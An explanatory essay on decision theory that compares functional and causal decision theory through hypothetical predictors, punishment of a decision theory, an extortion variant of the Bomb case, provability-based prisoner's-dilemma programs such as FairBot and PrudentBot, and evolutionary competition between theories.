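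Predictor Beta is an innocent driver. It looks for people who got stuck by accident, charges them the same tenth of their income, and leaves behind anyone it expects not to pay.

Predictor Gamma is an altruist. It rescues users of CDT for free, but it tries to charge users of FDT because they can keep a promise to pay. Gamma knows that they will be tempted to refuse or to pose as users of CDT, so it has resolved to let any user of FDT die if she won't commit to paying.

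The table shows what happens if all three predict perfectly and the user of FDT can't tell them apart.

| | Alpha is setting traps | Accident, and Beta comes by | Accident, and Gamma comes by |
|---|---|---|---|
| User of CDT | Stays at home | Dies | Gets a free ride |
| User of FDT who would pay | Falls into the trap and pays | Pays | Pays |
| User of FDT who would refuse | Stays at home | Dies | Dies |

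Alpha and Beta predict what an agent will do, so they treat the CDT user and the FDT user who would refuse to pay in the same way. Only Gamma punishes an agent for its decision theory. It gives one of these two users a free ride and lets the other die, although neither would pay.

The reader concluded that if nobody can fool these predictors, a user of FDT has to either keep FDT and risk meeting Alpha, or switch to CDT and risk being left behind by Beta. The reader leaned towards switching, because it seemed more likely that someone would put the user in the desert on purpose than that she would get stuck there by accident.

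That isn't a good enough reason. Let *a* be the chance that Alpha traps people who would pay, and *b* the chance of an accident with Beta nearby. Let T be what the payments cost her over her lifetime, and V the value of her life. If she would pay, she loses (a + b)T on average. If she would refuse, she loses bV. Refusing is better only when

a/b > V/T − 1

If her life is worth 20 times as much to her as the payments, traps would have to be more than 19 times as common as accidents.

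She can also refuse without giving up FDT. If traps are common enough, FDT recommends refusing everyone, which makes her as safe from Alpha as a user of CDT. If traps are rarer, she pays and does better than a user of CDT. So a user of FDT who knows how common traps are does at least as well as a user of CDT, whatever the mixture of Alphas and Betas. If she is wrong about how common traps are, she may do worse, which is why Alpha benefits from its disguise. A user of CDT doesn't run this risk, because she refuses in any case.

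But users of CDT are safe from Alpha only as long as they have no way to bind themselves. The reader pointed out that Alpha could offer a stranded user of CDT a binding commitment, such as a change to her code that would make her pay. Accepting would cause her to be rescued, so she would accept, and Alpha would then have a reason to trap her too. An agent that can rewrite its own code could bind itself without Alpha's help, by adding a component that destroys the agent if it breaks its promise or tries to remove the component. The reader thought such an agent might do well to give up in advance its ability to bind itself, although this would also prevent it from making beneficial commitments.

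### Hiding one's theory

A user of FDT who fears Alpha could keep her theory but try to look like a user of CDT. However, Beta relies on the same evidence as Alpha. If users of FDT learn to hide their theory, Beta can no longer predict which people in the desert would pay, so users of FDT lose the forecasts that used to get them rescued.

Suppose that each rescue costs Beta 40% of the payment it asks for, and that half the people in the desert would pay. If Beta can't tell who would pay, it receives 50% of the payment per passenger on average. It then makes a profit by rescuing everybody, including the users of CDT, who don't pay. If only a third of the people would pay, the average falls to 33%, and Beta rescues nobody. Users of FDT then die in the desert because Beta can't tell them apart from people who wouldn't pay.

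Alpha has to make the same calculation. If each trap costs Alpha 40% of a full payment and half its victims would pay, Alpha profits by trapping people at random. Hiding therefore protects FDT users from Alpha only if enough people would refuse to pay.

Casper thought that an agent might do better by hiding selectively. It could temporarily change its behaviour, and even its code, to get past a harmful predictor. The reader was sceptical. If a predictor suspects that an agent does this, it can learn little from the agent's record about what the agent will do next, and helpful predictors will stop trusting the agent as well.

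Casper replied that he meant predictors who rely on a pattern among the agents they usually meet. For example, a driver may have found that people who look him in the eye nearly always pay. Someone who knows this can train one hitchhiker to look drivers in the eye and then not pay. That can work for a long time if only one hitchhiker does it. But if the trick becomes popular, eye contact stops being a sign of honesty, and the driver has to look for another sign or stop giving rides.

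Casper and the reader agreed that the choice between CDT and FDT depends on how hostile an agent's surroundings are, though Casper still thought FDT had some important advantages. Neither had evidence about how often people meet an Alpha or a Beta.

### Who would gain by punishing a theory

Alpha and Beta both make money from their forecasts, but Casper's mind police gain nothing by destroying people, and inspecting an agent's code takes some effort. Unless someone has a reason to make that effort, the chance of meeting police who punish either FDT or CDT should be very small.

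Someone might penalize an agent for her decision theory because it is evidence of what she will do. A commenter on *The Dick Kick'em Paradox* describes a trader who would be open to fraud as soon as he agreed to a deal. He should trade only with people who predictably won't cheat him. If he has found that users of CDT usually cheat when they can get away with it, he might refuse to deal with any of them. An honest user of CDT, who would have kept the deal because she cares about other people, would then lose the trade because of her theory.

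This trader may look to her just like the mind police, but he uses her theory only to forecast her conduct. If she could prove that she would keep the deal, he would change his mind. The same proof would not sway the mind police, who don't care about her conduct.

Another comment on the same post compares two people whom the police might arrest. One tells people to hand over $200 or die, and the other hands out brochures that criticise the government. So far, both have only communicated. The commenter thinks it is reasonable to arrest the first, because his words are evidence that he will kill someone, but authoritarian to arrest the second.

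The brochures show that people sometimes punish others for their opinions, but often because of what they expect those people to do. A government that arrests its critics, for example, may fear a revolt. Religious persecution is a better example of punishing belief for its own sake, and one commenter could suggest only a religious war as a real counterpart to the mind reader. But religious persecutors punish people for their beliefs, not for how they calculate. If MacAskill is right that no human brain could do the calculations FDT requires, there may also be no human users of FDT to persecute.

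A predictor might also punish a theory to discourage people from using it. Blackmailers, for instance, would earn more if fewer people used FDT, since users of FDT refuse to pay. A blackmailer who punished a few users might frighten the others into switching to CDT. But all blackmailers would benefit even if only one did the punishing, so each would prefer to leave it to someone else. A blackmailer who did it anyway would punish everyone who refuses to pay, whatever their decision theory, because people who refuse out of pride are just as bad for business.

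Someone who wants to punish a decision theory's users usually dislikes something they do, and can achieve more by responding to that conduct than to the theory. The punisher has a practical reason to respond to the theory itself only when it is easier to identify than the conduct.

Friends and business partners sometimes seem to be an exception, because they care about how a person decides. Someone who keeps her promises only after checking that doing so benefits her is a less attractive friend than someone who never thinks of checking, even if neither has broken a promise yet. Much of this preference is also based on forecasting, since the first friend will probably break a promise when keeping it wouldn't benefit her. But some people would still prefer the second friend even if they were certain that both would keep every promise. They care about the reasoning itself, and mildly reward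 or punish it by choosing whom to spend time with.

### Predictors with something to lose

In 2026, a defender of FDT replied to MacAskill and Schwarz that many of the predictors in these thought experiments are really players in a game. In Parfit's hitchhiker and in Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, the predictor forecasts what the agent *would* do in a situation that may never come about. Ordinary players do this too. In the original ultimatum game, for example, the proposer may offer a fair share because she expects that the other player would reject a greedy offer.

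The defender applies this to MacAskill's Bomb, in which a long-dead predictor puts a bomb in the left box if she forecasts that the agent would pay $100 to take the right one. In the new version, an extortionist can encrypt a company's files. The company can pay $100 to recover them, or refuse and suffer a large loss. The extortionist also loses if the company refuses, because he has wasted his work and attracted police attention. He therefore attacks only if he predicts that the company would pay. He almost never attacks a company that would refuse, but on the very rare occasions when he wrongly expects such a company to pay, it loses its files.

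The only change to the original case is that the predictor now has something to lose. This makes her much more believable, because it gives her a reason to put bombs in front of people who pay and not those who don't. It also shows that the predictor in Bomb predicts what people will do, since a company that refuses to pay because the law forbids it is just as safe as one that uses FDT.

The defender thinks losing the files is an acceptable result of following a good policy. In his view, FDT's critics judge the one bad outcome while its supporters judge the whole policy, and the word "rational" doesn't settle which of them is right. This doesn't resolve the dispute between Schwarz and FDT's supporters, but it shows that people who have never heard of FDT have the same dispute whenever someone has to decide whether to carry out a commitment that is no longer beneficial.

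The defender also claims, correctly, that we can always redescribe such a predictor as maximising her own utility, but this doesn't help us judge whether the predictor is likely to exist. We could redescribe the mind police in the same way, by supposing that they enjoy destroying users of FDT. The extortionist is believable because he wants money, and we know that many people do.

If a predictor wants something, agents can sometimes change what it does. Gamma is an altruist, so it doesn't want anyone to die. If it predicts that a user of FDT will refuse to pay no matter what it threatens, its best option is to rescue her for free. But if she knows that Gamma will never give way, her best option is to pay. Each would therefore gain by being the first to make a commitment that the other can't ignore, and Gamma can keep policing FDT only if it does so first. The mind police don't have this weakness,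 because they want nothing from their victims.

### Programs that read each other's code

Barasz and colleagues studied programs that can read each other's code before they play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, whereas people can't inspect each other's reasoning directly. Suppose each program gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. A program called DefectBot always defects, and one called CooperateBot always cooperates.

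CliqueBot cooperates if its opponent's source code is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. J. V. Howard and Preston McAfee each described a program like this, and Moshe Tennenholtz later rediscovered it. If both players submit CliqueBot, they get 2 points each, and neither could do better by submitting something else. CliqueBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. But it defects even against a copy of itself written in slightly different notation. Barasz and colleagues write that a population of such programs would be close to "an all-out war between incompatible cliques".

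CliqueBot cooperates only with programs whose code is identical to its own, which makes it stricter than the mind police, who punish only those who use a particular theory. Its designers wanted a program that could cooperate without being betrayed, and weren't hostile to any theory. Checking that an opponent's code was the same was the simplest way to be sure how it would act, because its code was easier to identify than its conduct.

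FairBot predicts what its opponent will do by searching for a proof in Peano arithmetic (PA) that the opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if there is such a proof and defects otherwise. As long as PA proves only true sentences, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

When FairBot plays against itself, it isn't obvious what will happen, because each copy cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. Vladimir Slepnev showed that they both cooperate:

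1. Let C be the sentence "FairBot cooperates with FairBot".
2. FairBot's code makes it cooperate if PA proves C. PA can prove this about the code, so PA proves "if C is provable, then C is true".
3. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves C.
4. Both copies find the proof, and both cooperate.

FairBot also cooperates with versions of itself written in other programming languages, and even with some versions that search for proofs from different axioms.

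FairBot's one weakness is that it cooperates with CooperateBot, which gets it 2 points when it could have had 3. Barasz and colleagues think this is a mistake and not a kindness, because many things in the world behave like CooperateBot without being agents who deserve anything in return. Their example is a person with a cold who would rather stay at home than infect her friends. The virus could have mutated and put her in hospital, where it might have spread much further, but it didn't. In a sense the virus has "cooperated", but she has no reason to repay it by going out.

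PrudentBot corrects this by cooperating only if it can prove both that its opponent cooperates with it and that its opponent defects against DefectBot. CooperateBot cooperates with DefectBot, so PrudentBot defects against it. FairBot and PrudentBot meet both conditions, so PrudentBot cooperates with them. To prove the second condition, PrudentBot needs the extra axiom that PA is consistent. FairBot defects against DefectBot because PA doesn't prove that DefectBot cooperates, but PA can't prove that no such proof exists without proving its own consistency.

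PrudentBot also forecasts conduct, including conduct in a game that its opponent may never play. Barasz and colleagues show why this is necessary. They study *modal agents*, programs that base their choices only on what they can prove about how other programs act. If a modal agent considers only how its opponent would treat it, and provably cooperates with FairBot, it will also cooperate with CooperateBot.

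They also prove that no modal agent can be a mind policeman. If Peano arithmetic proves that two opponents always act alike, a modal agent treats them alike, even if their code differs. FairBot and PrudentBot are modal agents, but CliqueBot isn't.

The table gives the points that the program on the left gets against each opponent.

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | CliqueBot | FairBot | PrudentBot | Average |
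|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.8 |
| DefectBot | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.4 |
| CliqueBot | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.6 |
| FairBot | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.6 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.8 |

PrudentBot has the highest average, and no other program scores higher than it does against any opponent but CliqueBot, which cooperates only with its own copies. The averages give all five opponents equal weight. If more than a third of the opponents were CliqueBots and the rest were divided equally among the other four programs, CliqueBot would have the highest average.

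### No program does best against everyone

No program gets the best possible result against every opponent, because for any program X, someone can write an opponent that cooperates with every program except X. Barasz and colleagues add that a program can reward or punish others for any feature of their code. This is the mind police argument applied to programs instead of people.

Limiting the opponents to modal agents, which can't punish anyone for code alone, does not guarantee that some program is best. For any two modal agents that don't always play alike, a third cooperates with one and defects against the other. An example is TrollBot, which cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot. CooperateBot gets 2 points against TrollBot, and the other four programs in the table get 1. TrollBot predicts behavior but rewards foolish behavior, like the predictor who pays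 people a million dollars if they would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

Modal agents also have trouble telling some opponents apart. A program called JustBot cooperates with any program that provably cooperates with FairBot. A program could exploit JustBot by cooperating with FairBot's exact code and defecting against everything else. It would get 2 points from FairBot and 3 from JustBot. No modal agent can do this, because FairBot and JustBot behave the same way and a modal agent has to treat them alike.

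Barasz and colleagues also describe a series of FairBot variants, each needing a stronger consistency axiom than the last. They report, without a full proof, that any modal agent that defects against DefectBot fails to cooperate with any variant from some point in the series onwards. An agent could avoid this result by cooperating with DefectBot, but it would then get nothing from DefectBot.

They don't conclude that all programs are equally good. They suggest that PrudentBot is good enough against the modal agents one might expect to meet, which either ignore forecasts or respond to them sensibly. They don't expect a TrollBot or a JustBot to arise naturally, but they leave open whether anyone can make this reasoning precise.

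The scores give some support to the claims about TrollBot. It gets 2 points against CooperateBot, where DefectBot gets 3, and it does no better than DefectBot against the other programs in the table. Its designer would give up points to reward foolish behaviour. CliqueBot, however, gets 2 points against its own copies, while DefectBot never gets more than 1 unless its opponent cooperates. So a program that punishes other programs for their code could arise naturally if it had enough copies to cooperate with. It would discriminate against every program except its copies, rather than against one particular decision theory.

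These results assume that both programs can see each other's code and can trust that this code is what will run. The searches for proofs may also take far too long in practice. Barasz and colleagues warn that people's ability to read each other only very slightly resembles what these programs do. They think governments and companies may be closer to the programs than people are, but that applying the results to these institutions wouldn't be straightforward either.

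### Theories in competition

In a population where successful programs multiply, how common each opponent is depends on how well each program has done so far, so nobody has to choose it. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (Topper, 2020) puts FDT into competition with other theories in such a population. Each theory is a deterministic procedure, so two users of the same theory who have the same information, including whatever is relevant about the other players, will always make the same decision. They may still act differently if that decision is to toss a coin.

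Topper has little interest in which theory makes the most metaphysical sense, and would adopt whichever one maximises utility most effectively until a better one comes along. The paper reports that FDT performs well in classical game theory problems, as well as in the predictor cases where earlier work found it could outperform CDT and EDT. Payoffs in classical games depend on what the players do, so doing well in them means choosing well, and nobody punishes players for their decision theory.

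How well FDT competes can depend heavily on what players know about each other. Suppose, for example, that a share *s* of a population uses FDT and the rest use CDT, and that they meet in random pairs to play the prisoner's dilemma with the points given above.

If the players can recognise each other's theories, users of FDT cooperate with each other and defect against users of CDT. When a share s of the players use FDT, those players average 2s + (1 − s) = 1 + s points. Users of CDT always get 1 point, so FDT spreads however rare it is at first. Users of FDT treat other players differently according to their theory, but only because they can use it to predict who will cooperate.

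If the players can't recognise each other's theories, a user of FDT has to treat everyone alike. When she imagines cooperating, she imagines that all users of FDT cooperate, and expects 2s points. When she imagines defecting, she expects 1 point. She therefore cooperates if more than half the population uses FDT:

| Share using FDT | FDT recommends | Users of FDT average | Users of CDT average |
|---|---|---|---|
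| 40% | Defecting | 1 | 1 |
| 60% | Cooperating | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| 80% | Cooperating | 1.6 | 2.6 |

At 80%, users of FDT are right to cooperate, since they would get only 1 point each if they all defected. But users of CDT get one point more than users of FDT, so they multiply faster, until users of FDT are no longer a majority and stop cooperating. This closely resembles drnickbone's first problem, in which users of TDT make the best choice open to them and everyone else benefits from it. Users of FDT become a smaller share of the population here because others can benefit from their cooperation without returning it, even though there is no Omega and nobody is trying to predict or punish anything.

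We can also add mind police to the population in which players recognise each other's theories. Suppose the police take F points from every user of FDT in each round. Users of FDT then average 1 + s − F points, where s is the share of the population that uses FDT. They do better than users of CDT only if s is greater than F. If F is 0.3, FDT dies out when less than 30% of the population uses it and takes over when more than 30% does. Police who couldn't do much harm to an established theory could therefore stop a new one from becoming common.

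But the police would have to survive in this population too. If inspecting people costs them something and they don't keep the fines, they earn less than people who leave users of FDT alone, so their numbers will shrink over time. If they do keep the fines, they benefit from having more users of FDT, and it would be a mistake to set the fine so high that the theory dies out.
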